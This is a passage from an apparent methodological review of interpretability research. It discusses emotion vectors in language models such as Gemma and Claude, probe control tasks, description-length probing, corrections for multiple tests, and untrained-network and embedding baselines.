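Suppose the table from one text per emotion had a reliability of 0.1 and the other table had a reliability of 0.4. Even if the underlying arrangements were identical, the tables would correlate at only about 0.2. The observed values are lower than that, so the procedures may also measure different things. Estimating the reliability of each version would help show how much of the disagreement comes from low reliability and how much from a difference in what the procedures measure.

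The paper is also inconsistent about one of the sets of vectors it compared. According to the main text, they came from a model with numbers stored in 8 bits, but a figure caption gives 16 bits. The caption is probably right, because otherwise this test would be the same as the paper's test of numerical precision, which gave different results.

That precision test compared 16-bit and 8-bit versions of the same model, with the eight details held fixed. The tables correlated at 0.215 in Mistral and 0.527 in Llama. However, the models were writing their own texts, and a small rounding difference can change one word and then the rest of the story, so the comparison may have changed the texts as well as the precision. Hollowell tested precision on fixed stories and found that vectors computed with 16-bit and 32-bit numbers had cosine similarities of at least 0.9998. The two tests used different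 levels of precision, but the contrast suggests that researchers should keep the texts the same when they measure the effect of rounding.

The correlation between reading and writing at the same precision was 0.091 in Mistral and 0.355 in Llama. When the precision also differed, the correlation rose to 0.409 in Mistral and fell slightly, to 0.325, in Llama. A further difference between procedures would not normally make their results agree better, so the Mistral figures are probably noisy, or the effects of the changes partly cancel out. In either case, a single correlation between two published studies can't show which difference caused a disagreement.

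The model families agreed closely under the fixed procedure, but they all read the same passages, so their agreement doesn't show that the result would hold for a new set of texts.

### Emotion vectors on ordinary text

Stories written on request might exaggerate emotions or repeat the same gestures, so Hollowell applied Gemma's 171 emotion vectors to 47,274 existing documents, including web text and chatbot conversations, and made three measurements that are easy to misread.

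The first was whether vectors that point in similar directions also become active on the same tokens. Hollowell had stored activations for every token only in the 723 documents that activated the vectors most strongly. In those documents, the table of shared activity correlated at 0.907 with the table of cosine similarities. The correlation was still 0.895 after removing each document's average and 0.894 after leaving out the tokens with the most extreme activations, so neither the documents' topics nor a few unusual tokens explain it.

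However, much of this agreement follows from the arithmetic. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.6. If each activation consisted of two independent random numbers with equal spread, the activity along these two directions would also correlate at 0.6. Noise would therefore reproduce any table of cosine similarities, as long as it varied equally in every direction. Real activations don't vary equally, so 0.907 wasn't guaranteed, but it mainly shows that the vectors keep their relations to one another when applied to new text. It is weak evidence that emotions in ordinary text have the same arrangement as emotions in Claude's stories. Testing that would require extracting new vectors from ordinary text and comparing them with the vectors from the stories.

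Hollowell also measured which token activated each vector most. For 90 of the 171 vectors, or about 53 percent, it was a numeral, a punctuation mark or other symbol, a blank, or a function word such as "the". At least 90 peaks were therefore misleading, and there may be more, because Hollowell did not judge whether the other 81 tokens were related to the emotion.

Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often, 66 percent of the time compared with 51.5 percent for the emotion vectors in the same test. So the problem comes partly from looking at extreme activations, whatever the direction represents. The gap suggests that emotion vectors are more likely than random directions to peak on meaningful words, but the evidence is weaker than 171 independent vectors would provide, because many of the vectors have the same peak. For example, eight of the ten vectors related to joy peaked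 on the same numeral in the same document.

Many of these numerals come from labels such as "NAME_1", which had replaced people's names in the chatbot conversations. The peak often fell on the label's digit in a sentence about how that person felt. It might fall there by accident, or the model might gather information about a person's feelings at the person's name. Hollowell cites Tigges and colleagues, who found in 2023 that language models partly summarise sentiment at names and punctuation. To tell whether the model does this here, a researcher would have to change the activations at those positions and see whether the model loses track of the emotion.

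For the third measurement, Hollowell took the 20 documents that activated each vector most, 3,420 in all counting repeats, and looked for the word for that emotion. Only 148 contained it, and the strongest activation fell on it in only 9 of those. This is good evidence that the vectors do more than detect the names of their emotions. It also means we can't assume that the model represents the emotion at the single most active token.

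Still, 9 out of 148 is far more than chance, because the documents in the stored pool average about 1,150 tokens and a token picked at random would rarely be the emotion word. Hollowell also found that the passages around the peaks usually fit the emotion, even when the peak token didn't. The vectors are better for finding emotional passages than particular words, so researchers who illustrate them with highlighted text should also show the text around the peak token.

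The passages also show fewer distinctions than the map. The lists of top passages for the 16 fear-related vectors had 320 entries but only 72 different peaks, many in descriptions of physical symptoms such as a racing heart. The map separates "frightened" from "scared", but their strongest passages are almost identical.

### Other datasets and other languages

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, compared generated text with human-written text. The generated text consisted of neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions, which kept the content roughly constant. They calculated the average activation for each emotion in versions of the open models Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral. They then did the same for eight datasets of human writing, including English tweets and news headlines, German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Hindi short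 stories and French texts for children.

The averages for the same emotion in generated and human text had cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.94, depending on the model and on whether the text was in English. Interpreting these figures requires knowing how similar the averages for different emotions were, such as generated joy and human anger, because activations can be similar for reasons unrelated to emotion. In Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* found an average cosine similarity of 0.64 between neutral sentences such as "Today is Tuesday."

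Other measures in the study agreed less well. The distances between activations often changed considerably from one dataset to another, and about half of the layers in the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 showed severe distortion. Probes identified the emotion in human writing with an average accuracy of 39 to 47 percent, which was above chance. Reichman and colleagues conclude that the directions carry over between datasets, but the exact distances do not. This supports using a direction to look for an emotion in new text more than it supports the claim that the whole map stays the same.

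The axes were also in a different order from those in Claude. Reichman and colleagues read the first component as valence, the second as dominance, the third as a tendency to approach or avoid, and the fourth as perhaps arousal. But they assigned these labels from the order of a few emotions. Their second component has fear and sadness at one end and happiness and surprise at the other, so it could just as well be called valence. Comparing it with human dominance ratings would be a better test.

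In *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure*, Ries, Deas and McKeown (2026) used personal accounts from sites such as Reddit and YouTube, in which people described their own state with phrases like "I feel uplifted". They took the 200 most common emotion terms in each of English, Spanish, French and Mandarin. In each of three open models, they averaged each term's activations over up to 20 passages, then grouped terms with similar activations.

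At first, the emotion terms grouped largely by language. In the middle layers, only 13 to 27 percent of translation pairs fell into the same group. After the researchers statistically removed the similarity that comes from sharing a language, the figure rose to between 61 and 81 percent, compared with 16 to 21 percent expected by chance. The models therefore represent emotion terms in partly the same way across languages, but this is clear only after correcting for language. The researchers counted two terms as translations if the model itself translated them into the same English word, so the result shows that a model gives similar activations to words it translates alike. Bilingual speakers might pair some of the words differently.

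Unlike the stories for Claude, these passages contained the emotion words, and the researchers took the activations from those words. The findings are therefore more about what a word means in context than about an emotion that a reader has to infer from someone's behaviour.

Some differences between languages match earlier research on people. In all three models, "angry" was among the five terms closest to "frustrated" in English. In Spanish, the terms closest to "frustrado" included words for discouraged and distressed. A perfect match between the maps for two languages would be suspicious, because speakers of different languages don't use emotion words in exactly the same way.

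Ries and colleagues also measured how easily a probe could learn valence and arousal ratings from the activations. Valence was easier to learn than arousal in every language and model. For French and Spanish terms, the probes learned valence ratings of the English translations more easily than ratings of the original words. Mandarin did not show this pattern, and Ministral, which was probably trained on less Mandarin, represented valence less clearly in Mandarin than in the other languages. The quality of the French ratings may explain part of the French result, since they did not come from native speakers, but native speakers did provide the Spanish ratings. A model's representation of Spanish emotion terms may thus fit English ratings better than Spanish ones, and a researcher who has only English ratings would not notice the difference.

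These studies change the texts, but they also change the emotions, the averaging method and often the models. Hollowell proposes a more direct test that would keep the Claude procedure fixed but replace Claude's stories with stories by another model or by people. Researchers could then measure how much the map depends on the writer. If it stayed the same, they would no longer have to describe it as a map of emotion in Claude's writing.

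## Checking what the probe and the statistics can find by themselves

A linear probe can reproduce human ratings exactly even when the activations contain nothing related to emotion, and a search through enough layers will find a good correlation by chance. Carefully choosing words and stories doesn't prevent either problem. Researchers therefore need to know how well the same probe or search would do with meaningless labels.

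### Why a perfect fit can mean nothing

A straight line can pass through any two points, and a flat surface can pass through any three. The pattern continues in higher dimensions, so when each activation has 4,608 numbers, as in Gemma 2 27B, a linear probe can match any labels for up to 4,609 items, barring exact coincidences among the activations. The emotion map has only 171 items, so a probe can reproduce their valence scores perfectly, but it can also reproduce the number of letters in each emotion word or 171 rolls of a die.

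Averaging each vector over more stories doesn't help, because there are still only 171 items. The probe, like the fitted valence and arousal axes, can only be tested on items left out of training. A probe trained on dice rolls can't predict the rolls for new words, but one trained on valence can succeed if pleasantness affects the new words' activations as it affected those of the training words.

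Even on new items, the correlation expected by chance can differ from zero. Suppose a researcher leaves out one word at a time, and the probe has learned nothing, so it predicts the average rating of the remaining words. Leaving out a pleasant word lowers that average and leaving out an unpleasant one raises it, so the predictions correlate with the ratings at exactly −1. Researchers can estimate the chance level by running the whole procedure on random labels.

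### Random labels that stay with the word

The standard way to measure what a probe can learn by itself comes from research on grammar. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied ELMo, a 2018 language model, using probes that assigned each word one of 45 parts of speech. They also built a control task with the same sentences and 45 labels. They gave each distinct word one random label, drawn in the same proportions as the real labels, and used it wherever the word occurred. For example, "run" might be labeled an adjective in every sentence.

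These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives their results, in percent, for three probes on ELMo's first layer.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
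| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The network with 1,000 hidden units scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the control task. Its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo, because when a probe can memorise this well, its accuracy depends less on the representation.

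The flexible probe also made different mistakes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", it often mislabelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, an error the linear probe made less often. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the flexible probe had found separate signs of a plural and of a name, and had combined them itself.

Hewitt and Liang then compared ELMo's two layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer, at 97.2 percent against 96.6, and earlier researchers had also found the first layer better for parts of speech. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. They suggested that words are easier to identify in the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe uses their identity as a shortcut. They left open which layer represents parts of speech better.

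### Words the probe has never seen

A probe can only guess the random label of a word that was missing from its training data. The best possible control accuracy is therefore the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest. If every test word is new, even the most flexible probe will score at chance on the control task, so subtracting that score will not correct for the probe's flexibility.

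The mistake can even raise the result. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) probed two models for twelve properties at 19 stages of training. Five of the properties were statistics about how often words and word sequences occur. For these, the test set contained only words or sequences absent from the training set, and the researchers scored predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. The control probes had negative scores throughout, so subtracting them made selectivity higher than the real score. For some properties, selectivity exceeded 1, the R² of a perfect probe.

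Wang and colleagues found that probes learned random labels attached to words more easily than the real labels for two grammatical properties that depend more on the sentence than on the word. Selectivity for these properties was therefore negative at every stage. This shows only that word identity was easier to read, and the models may still have contained the grammatical information. The researchers advise interpreting these two properties with caution and report the raw scores for all twelve properties.

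*Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, gave each question in a visual test a fixed random answer from A to D. It tested the probes by five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the items and tests on the rest. If each question occurs only once, the probe was not trained on any of the random answers it is tested on, so control accuracy should stay near 25 percent. Selectivity then measures only how far the probe's accuracy on the real answers exceeds chance.

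### A control task for valence

For valence, a researcher can shuffle the human ratings among the emotion words. "Serene" might receive the rating of "furious", and every story about a serene character would then keep that score. Shuffling preserves the spread of the ratings, which freshly invented numbers might not. The researcher trains the same probe at the same layer on the activations of individual stories, once with the real ratings and once with the shuffled ones, and tests both probes in two ways:

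| Test stories | What the control probe can do | How to use the control |
|---|---|---|
| New stories about emotions in the training set | Recognise the emotion and recall its score | Subtract its score from the real one |
| Stories about emotions left out of training | Only guess | Repeat with many shuffles to find the range of chance scores |

In the first test, the new stories should also be about new topics, because the probe may otherwise just detect a familiar situation. Both probes can do well, but the shuffled scores will usually be harder to learn. Hollowell found a cosine similarity of 0.987 between Gemma's vectors for "afraid" and "scared". If the two vectors are equally long, the gap between them is about 16 percent of that length. The real ratings of the two words are similar, but if the shuffle gives "afraid" a 2 and "scared" an 8, the probe has to rely on that small gap to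 separate them. High selectivity in this test therefore means that emotions with similar vectors tend to have similar valence.

The second test comes closer to testing the claim that the model has a valence axis, but near-synonyms can make it too easy. A probe that has learned the rating of "afraid" will do well on "scared" simply because the two words' vectors are similar. To prevent this, the researcher can leave whole families of words out of the training set, such as all the words for fear.

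If there are too few families for that, a stricter control is to give all the words in a family the same random score, since near-synonyms also have roughly the same valence. If a probe predicts these random scores for new words as well as it predicts valence, it may be recognising families rather than any order among them.

### Control accuracy also depends on the model

Control tasks rest on the assumption that random labels test only the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, checked this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and on a copy with randomly reset weights. In one method, they trained a prefix, a set of adjustable vectors placed before the text, to make the language model itself output the part of speech.

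| Method | Control accuracy, trained GPT-2 | Control accuracy, reset GPT-2 | Selectivity, trained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 48.8 | 35.8 | 40.8 |
| Small neural network | 69.6 | 45.7 | 24.4 |
| Trained prefix | 74.5 | 7.7 | 19.8 |

The labels and methods were the same for both networks, but control accuracy was sharply lower on the reset network. Control accuracy therefore measures both how much a method can memorise and how easily it can identify words in a particular representation.

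The prefix had the lowest selectivity, so by that measure it was the method most prone to learning the task by itself. But when tested with real labels on the reset network, it learned the least by itself. It reached only 13.1 percent, barely better than the 12.6 percent from always choosing the most common label, while the linear probe reached 38.8 percent and the small network 47.9 percent.

Both measures favoured the linear probe over the other ordinary probe, so selectivity is still a reasonable guide for choosing between probes on the same layer, but it is a poor way to rank layers or models. A layer that separates the 171 emotions more clearly also makes their random scores easier to memorise, so a better representation of emotion could have lower selectivity.

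*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends reporting control tasks, using the simplest adequate probe, and checking that results hold across random seeds and data splits. It also says high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". This claim is too strong. In Klein's restaurant reviews, the "service" probe partly measured opinions of the food. A control task with random labels would not have revealed this, because the probe was using a real correlation rather than memorising.

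### Counting bits instead of correct answers

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how much effort it takes to learn the labels. They imagine two people who both have the activations, but only one of whom has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. The easier version of their method sends the labels in blocks:

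L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(correct labels in block i + 1)

Here L is the description length in bits, K is the number of possible labels and t₁ is the number of items in the first block. The sender transmits the first block's labels without a probe, using log₂ K bits per label. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on that block, and after each later block they retrain it on everything sent so far. A probe trained on the first i blocks assigns probability pᵢ to the correct labels of the next block. The higher pᵢ is, the fewer bits that next block needs.

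Suppose eight stories are each labeled "pleasant" or "unpleasant". The first two labels take 1 bit each to encode. If the probe then assigns the next two correct labels a probability of 0.7 each, they take 0.51 bits each. If it assigns the last four a probability of 0.9 each, they take 0.15 bits each. The total is about 3.6 bits, compared with 8 bits without a probe. If the labels are random and the probe learns them more slowly, assigning probabilities of 0.5 to the next two correct labels and 0.6 to the last four, the total is about 6.9 bits.

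Voita and Titov applied the method to Hewitt and Liang's task, using a probe with two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control | Description length, real / control (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed word representations | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

On the fixed word representations, the probe was more accurate with the random labels than with the real ones, but the random labels took far more bits. Description length also favours the first layer over the second, whereas selectivity favours the second. Selectivity penalises layers where words are easy to identify, while the description length of the real labels does not. The control column supports Li and colleagues' objection, since the same random labels took more than twice as many bits at the second layer as at the bottom.

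Description length was also more stable than accuracy. The accuracy ranking of the first and second layers reversed between two random seeds, while the layers' description lengths remained clearly different. On the fixed word representations, accuracy favoured the wrong task in eight of ten probe designs, while description length did so in none.

Ries and colleagues used this method to find that valence is easier to learn than arousal in four languages. Their probes predict a rating instead of choosing a label, and the score is the number of bits per passage. All the passages for an emotion term have the same rating. If a term's passages are split across blocks, the probe can memorise the rating from an earlier block, which shortens the code for later ones. That alone wouldn't explain why valence is easier than arousal, because the passages are the same for both. It could affect comparisons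 between languages if a model's activations identify terms more clearly in one language than in another.

### Forty-five words and 138 chances

The comparison with the 1977 norms doesn't involve training a probe, but it can still produce a match by chance. With 45 rated words, a correlation beyond 0.29 in either direction is significant at the usual 5 percent level, so unrelated numbers would produce one that large one time in 20. That rate applies to a single correlation chosen in advance. Gemma has 46 layers, so correlating the first three components with valence at every layer makes 138 tests, and about seven of them should pass 0.29 in either direction by chance.

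The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. For 138 tests, the threshold for each becomes 0.05 / 138, or about 0.00036, which requires a much larger correlation:

| Search | Tests | Correlation needed with 45 words |
|---|---|---|
| One component at one layer | 1 | 0.29 |
| Three components at one layer | 3 | 0.36 |
| Three components at 46 layers | 138 | 0.51 |
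| The same search for valence and arousal | 276 | 0.53 |

This correction is too strict when the tests overlap. In Gemma, the similarity tables for layers 27 to 34 match the table for layer 31 at 0.999 on average, so these eight layers offer little more than one chance of a lucky result. But a researcher can't count them as one test, because similar tables can still give different results. The tables for layers 22 to 26 match layer 31's at 0.98, yet the second component's correlation with arousal has the opposite sign at layer 26.

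With a permutation test, the researcher doesn't have to count how many of the 138 correlations are independent. The researcher shuffles the ratings among the 45 words, recalculates all the correlations, and records the largest, ignoring its sign. Repeating this several thousand times shows how large the best result tends to be by chance, and the real best result should exceed 95 percent of these values. Shuffling the ratings doesn't change the activations, so the overlap between layers is the same in the shuffled searches as in the real one.

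Hollowell fixed layer 31 in advance and used the Claude study's pairing of components with ratings, so the main correlations of 0.72 and 0.67 need no such correction. They would pass the strict threshold anyway. Hollowell also reports that the arousal correlations of 0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26 differ reliably from zero, but this tests each layer separately. In absolute value, both exceed the single-layer threshold of 0.29 but fall short of the strict threshold of 0.51. The reversals of sign across layers are therefore plausible but less certain than the correlation at layer 31. The similar values at adjacent layers add little evidence, because the vectors at those layers are so similar.

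### Why 0.81 and 0.72 can't be told apart

Hollowell estimated sampling error by drawing 45 words at random from the original 45, allowing repeats, and recalculating the correlations, 10,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the results ran from 0.54 to 0.85 for valence and from 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal. Claude's correlations of 0.81 and 0.66 fall inside these ranges.

If the valence correlations of 0.81 and 0.72 each came from a separate set of 45 words and the true correlations were equal, a gap at least this large would appear about 30% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size would require about 330 rated words per model, nearly twice the study's whole list.

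Because both studies used the same 45 words, a paired comparison would be more sensitive. It would resample the words, calculate both models' correlations on each sample, and take the difference. This requires every word's position in both maps. Without such a test, the two figures are not good evidence that Claude's valence axis is more human-like than Gemma's.

These ranges also leave out some of the uncertainty. Resampling words shows how much the result depends on which words have ratings, but it keeps the same stories, neutral texts and human raters. In van der Ben and colleagues' study, changing the writer of the stories was enough to shift the arousal correlation. Near-synonyms add more uncertainty. If the 45 words were 15 sets of three synonyms, and each set behaved like one word, the threshold for a single test would rise from 0.29 to 0.51.

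### What a shuffle rules out

Hollowell also shuffled the ratings 5,000 times for the two main correlations. No shuffle matched either one. The p-value is

p = (shuffles at least as strong as the real result + 1) / (shuffles + 1)

which here is 1 / 5,001, or about 0.0002. That is the smallest value 5,000 shuffles can give, so it doesn't show how much stronger than chance the result is.

This test is good evidence that the ratings and the positions of the words are related, but it doesn't distinguish between explanations that both predict a relation. Shuffling the ratings destroys the match just as thoroughly whether the order of the emotions comes entirely from the vocabulary of the stories or the network computes it, so a smaller p-value would not favour either explanation.

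Shuffling a probe's labels has the same limit. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports probes that distinguish three states of the evidence available to a language model. Their accuracy ranged from 69 to 91 percent across 13 models with 90 million to 32 billion parameters. With shuffled labels, it was between 32.6 and 34.1 percent in every model. Any probe trained on shuffled labels should score about 33.3 percent on new examples, the same as guessing. The control can expose a faulty scoring procedure, but it doesn't show what information the successful probes used.

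*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) compares a probe that recognises ten emotions in written descriptions with a shuffled control and two more demanding baselines. The probe identified 63.6 percent of new examples correctly. When trained on shuffled labels, it scored 10.6 percent, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing. That 53-point gap makes the result look very strong. But a classifier that used only weighted word counts reached 54.6 percent, and a probe on the model's token embeddings reached 54.5, so the original probe's advantage over these baselines was only about 9 points.

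## Baselines: untrained networks, token embeddings and word counts

Shuffling the labels breaks the link between the texts and the emotions, so a real result will beat the shuffled ones whatever explains that link. A baseline keeps the real labels and removes part of the model. If the human-like pattern is still there, the missing part wasn't needed to produce it.

### What each baseline removes

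Take the simplest kind of emotion vector, which averages the fixed vectors in the token-embedding table over the stories without running any layers. For an emotion e, it equals

vₑ = Σ (share of word w in the stories for e − average share of w over all emotions) × u(w)

where the sum runs over every word w in the vocabulary and u(w) is the table's vector for that word. The bracket contains only word counts. The vectors u(w) contain what the model has learned about each word by itself. Running the layers replaces u(w) with a vector that also depends on the words before it.

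Suppose the fear stories often contain "trembled", the anxiety stories "shook" and the joy stories "laughed", and the stories are otherwise alike. In a bag-of-words baseline, which uses only word counts, the three emotions are equally different because they share none of these words. In a trained embedding table, "trembled" and "shook" probably have similar vectors, so fear is close to anxiety and far from joy. Only the model's layers can represent "shook" differently when someone shook with fear than when someone shook with laughter.

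An untrained network has random vectors in place of u(w). Random vectors of 4,608 numbers, the length of Gemma 2 27B's activations, are almost perpendicular to one another, so multiplying the word counts by them changes the cosine similarity between two emotions by only about 0.015. An untrained network therefore holds a scrambled copy of the word counts even before its layers do any processing.

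| Baseline | What it keeps | What it removes | If it matches the trained layer, the result is no evidence that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | The design, and a consistent vector for each word | All learning | Training produced the pattern |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | Learned word meaning | Everything the layers learned | The layers learned to produce the pattern |
| Token embeddings | Learned word meaning | Word order and context | The pattern depends on context |
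| Word counts | The vocabulary of the texts | Word meaning, order and the network | The pattern needs a neural network |

When a baseline matches a trained layer's result, the match doesn't show whether the two get that result in the same way.

### Interpretable features in untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested a popular method, the sparse autoencoder, on untrained networks. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses each activation as a list of features, and researchers hope each feature will correspond to one recognisable concept. In most of these experiments, the list was 64 times as long as the activation, with up to 32 features active at once.

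Because there are too many features to read by hand, researchers often have a language model describe them. The model is given passages in which a feature is active and writes a description. It is then given other passages with some tokens marked, and uses the description to judge whether those tokens activate the feature. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correctly marked passage ranks above a randomly chosen incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

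Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each autoencoder they trained. The autoencoders came from Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared five versions of the network:

| Version | Token embeddings | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomised except for embeddings | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
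| Fully randomised | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained ones | Random, in the same way |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Noise control | A new random vector each time a word occurs | Trained |

In the larger models, the scores for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped. The noise control scored close to chance, which helps explain the overlap. In the random networks, "papers" has the same vector every time it occurs, so a feature can respond to it. The noise control gives the word a new vector each time, so no feature can respond to it consistently, even though the layers are fully trained.

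The examples fit this explanation. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter network, one feature responded to "papers", another to "trainers" and a third to the fragment "Fest". A feature that responds to one word is easy to describe and check, so it can get a high score. A feature described as "fear" could likewise score well just by responding to that word.

To separate the trained network from the others, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained networks, while in the random networks it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. High entropy alone doesn't identify a trained network, since the noise control had it throughout. But in the 6.9-billion-parameter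 model, only the trained version had features that were both spread over many tokens and well described.

Trained and random networks don't always score alike. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one, and earlier researchers had found a clear gap between trained and random networks with a single layer. Another group found that autoencoders recovered much more of the structure of chess games from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because many of its concepts already have their own rare words, while a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. They claim only that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones.

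The method of randomising the network also matters. On several measures, the re-randomised networks were more like the trained networks than the networks at step 0 were. This is probably because training changes the size of the weights, and only re-randomising keeps their trained size. Researchers who compare a trained model only with its state before training could mistake this difference in weight size for something the model learned.

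### A test against a hundred random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows the same problem with sentiment. The researchers took BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and replaced all its weights with random numbers. They gave this network 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. At some layers, some principal components correlated with whether the review was positive, with statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than guessing.

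A correction for the number of tests would remove the correlations but not the probe's success, because a random BERT still gives "awful" and "wonderful" different vectors, and a probe can learn which of these vectors tend to appear in positive reviews. The paper therefore proposes comparing the trained network with many random ones. The researcher runs the whole analysis on each random network and calculates a p-value as for shuffled labels, with random networks in place of shuffles. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.048, barely below the 5 percent level. The paper uses 100, which lowers the minimum to about 0.0099.

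The sentiment test used 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was reliably better than the same probe on random copies of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies, and that margin was much smaller than their margin over always choosing the most common label.

BERT may still represent sentiment. The later layers showed a clear upward trend compared with the random copies, and a larger sample might have confirmed it. The paper similarly notes that much of the information about parts of speech is already in the embeddings and survives random layers, so a layer that fails the test may still contain it. But the probe's accuracy on such a layer isn't evidence that training put the information there.

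The third experiment kept the trained embeddings of a small Pythia model and randomised only the layers. The task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after all the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the embeddings.

The paper also reports these differences in standard deviations. The embeddings beat guessing by about 100 standard deviations, and the trained network beat the random layers by about 25 at the end. The trained layers improved the prediction only slightly, but the random copies perform so similarly that even a small improvement is many standard deviations. The gain in R² is a better measure of how much the layers contribute.

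Besides random networks, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests using partly trained networks, networks with only some layers randomised, and random rotations of the activations in this test. A rotation can test claims about individual numbers in an activation, but it can't test an emotion map, because it doesn't change the distances between emotions or each principal component's share of the variance. The paper reports similar false findings for other methods, including some causal ones.

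### The emotion map before any layer runs

Hollowell applied the embedding baseline to the full emotion study on Gemma 2 27B. For each of the 205,200 stories, Hollowell averaged the token embeddings from the 50th token onward. Hollowell then followed the same steps as for the layers, including removing the directions found in neutral dialogues, which were recalculated from the dialogues' embeddings. The table compares the result with layer 31, the study's main layer.

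| Measure | Embedding table | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| First component and human valence ratings | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Second component and human arousal ratings | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Variance on the first two components | 23.1% and 14.5% | 26.7% and 13.4% |
| Agreement with layer 31's similarity table | 0.88 | 1 |
| Agreement with layer 31's ten groups of emotions | 0.48 | 0.69 between random starts |
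| Similarity of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |
| Similarity of "joyful" and "happy" | 0.916 | 0.977 |

Much of the map is already present in the token embeddings. Near-synonyms are close together, the variance splits in nearly the same way as at layer 31, and the groups match layer 31's about as well as the two least similar groupings of layer 31 match each other (0.47). The similarity table agrees with layer 31's as well as the tables from the first dozen layers do, at 0.89 on average, so these early layers seem to bring the map little closer to its later form.

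The valence correlation falls from 0.72 to 0.48 when Hollowell removes the layers, so the layers don't account for all of it. The remaining 0.48 could come from what Gemma learned about the words or from the word counts alone, and the baseline doesn't show which. A simple way to find out would be to shuffle the rows of the embedding table, so that each token gets another token's vector, and repeat the analysis. This would remove the learned meanings but keep the counts, and it would take much less compute than running all the stories through many random copies of a 27-billion-parameter network.

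Hollowell later repeated the baseline on all six Gemma 2 models. The results for the embedding tables depend heavily on whether one removes the neutral directions:

| Vectors | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding table, neutral directions removed | 0.479 to 0.507 | 0.125 to 0.179 |
| Embedding table, raw | 0.029 to 0.074 in the four smaller models, 0.378 and 0.380 in the two largest | 0.193 to 0.325 |
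| Two-thirds of the way through the layers | 0.711 to 0.777 | 0.363 to 0.668 |

In the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, valence appears on the first component only after this cleaning. Hollowell suggests that the raw first component mostly reflects general properties of tokens, perhaps how common they are or how the text is formatted. If so, the raw vectors already contained valence, but on other components. However, cleaning lowered the arousal correlation in all six models. A study should report both versions so that readers can see how much the valence finding depends on cleaning, and don't conclude from the raw vectors alone that the smaller models' tables contain no valence.

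Emotion vectors built from token embeddings are also arranged similarly across models. Hollowell fitted a rotation and rescaling from one model's embedding-based vectors to another's, leaving some emotions out of the fit. For all thirty ordered pairs of models, each left-out emotion's mapped vector was closest to the second model's vector for the same emotion. The models' layers had passed almost the same test, which had suggested a common map of emotion. The embedding result means that this map doesn't depend on anything the layers compute.

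### Is arousal missing from the embeddings?

Hollowell concludes that Gemma's representation of arousal has to be built in its layers. The difference between a correlation of 0.18 in the embedding table and 0.67 in the layers suggests that the layers contribute a great deal, but it is weaker evidence that the table contains no information about arousal. With 45 rated words, a correlation of 0.18 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.12 to 0.45. The test also covers only the second component, and the component that tracks arousal varies even among the layers.

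Research on older word vectors suggests that arousal may be elsewhere in the embedding table. Hollis and Westbury (2016), in *The principals of meaning*, studied word2vec, a 2013 method that learns one fixed vector per word by predicting the words around it. They extracted the principal components of the vectors for 12,344 English words and correlated each component with human ratings and simple properties of the words. They labelled a component only if it and a rating or property were each other's strongest match.

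| Component | Label | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
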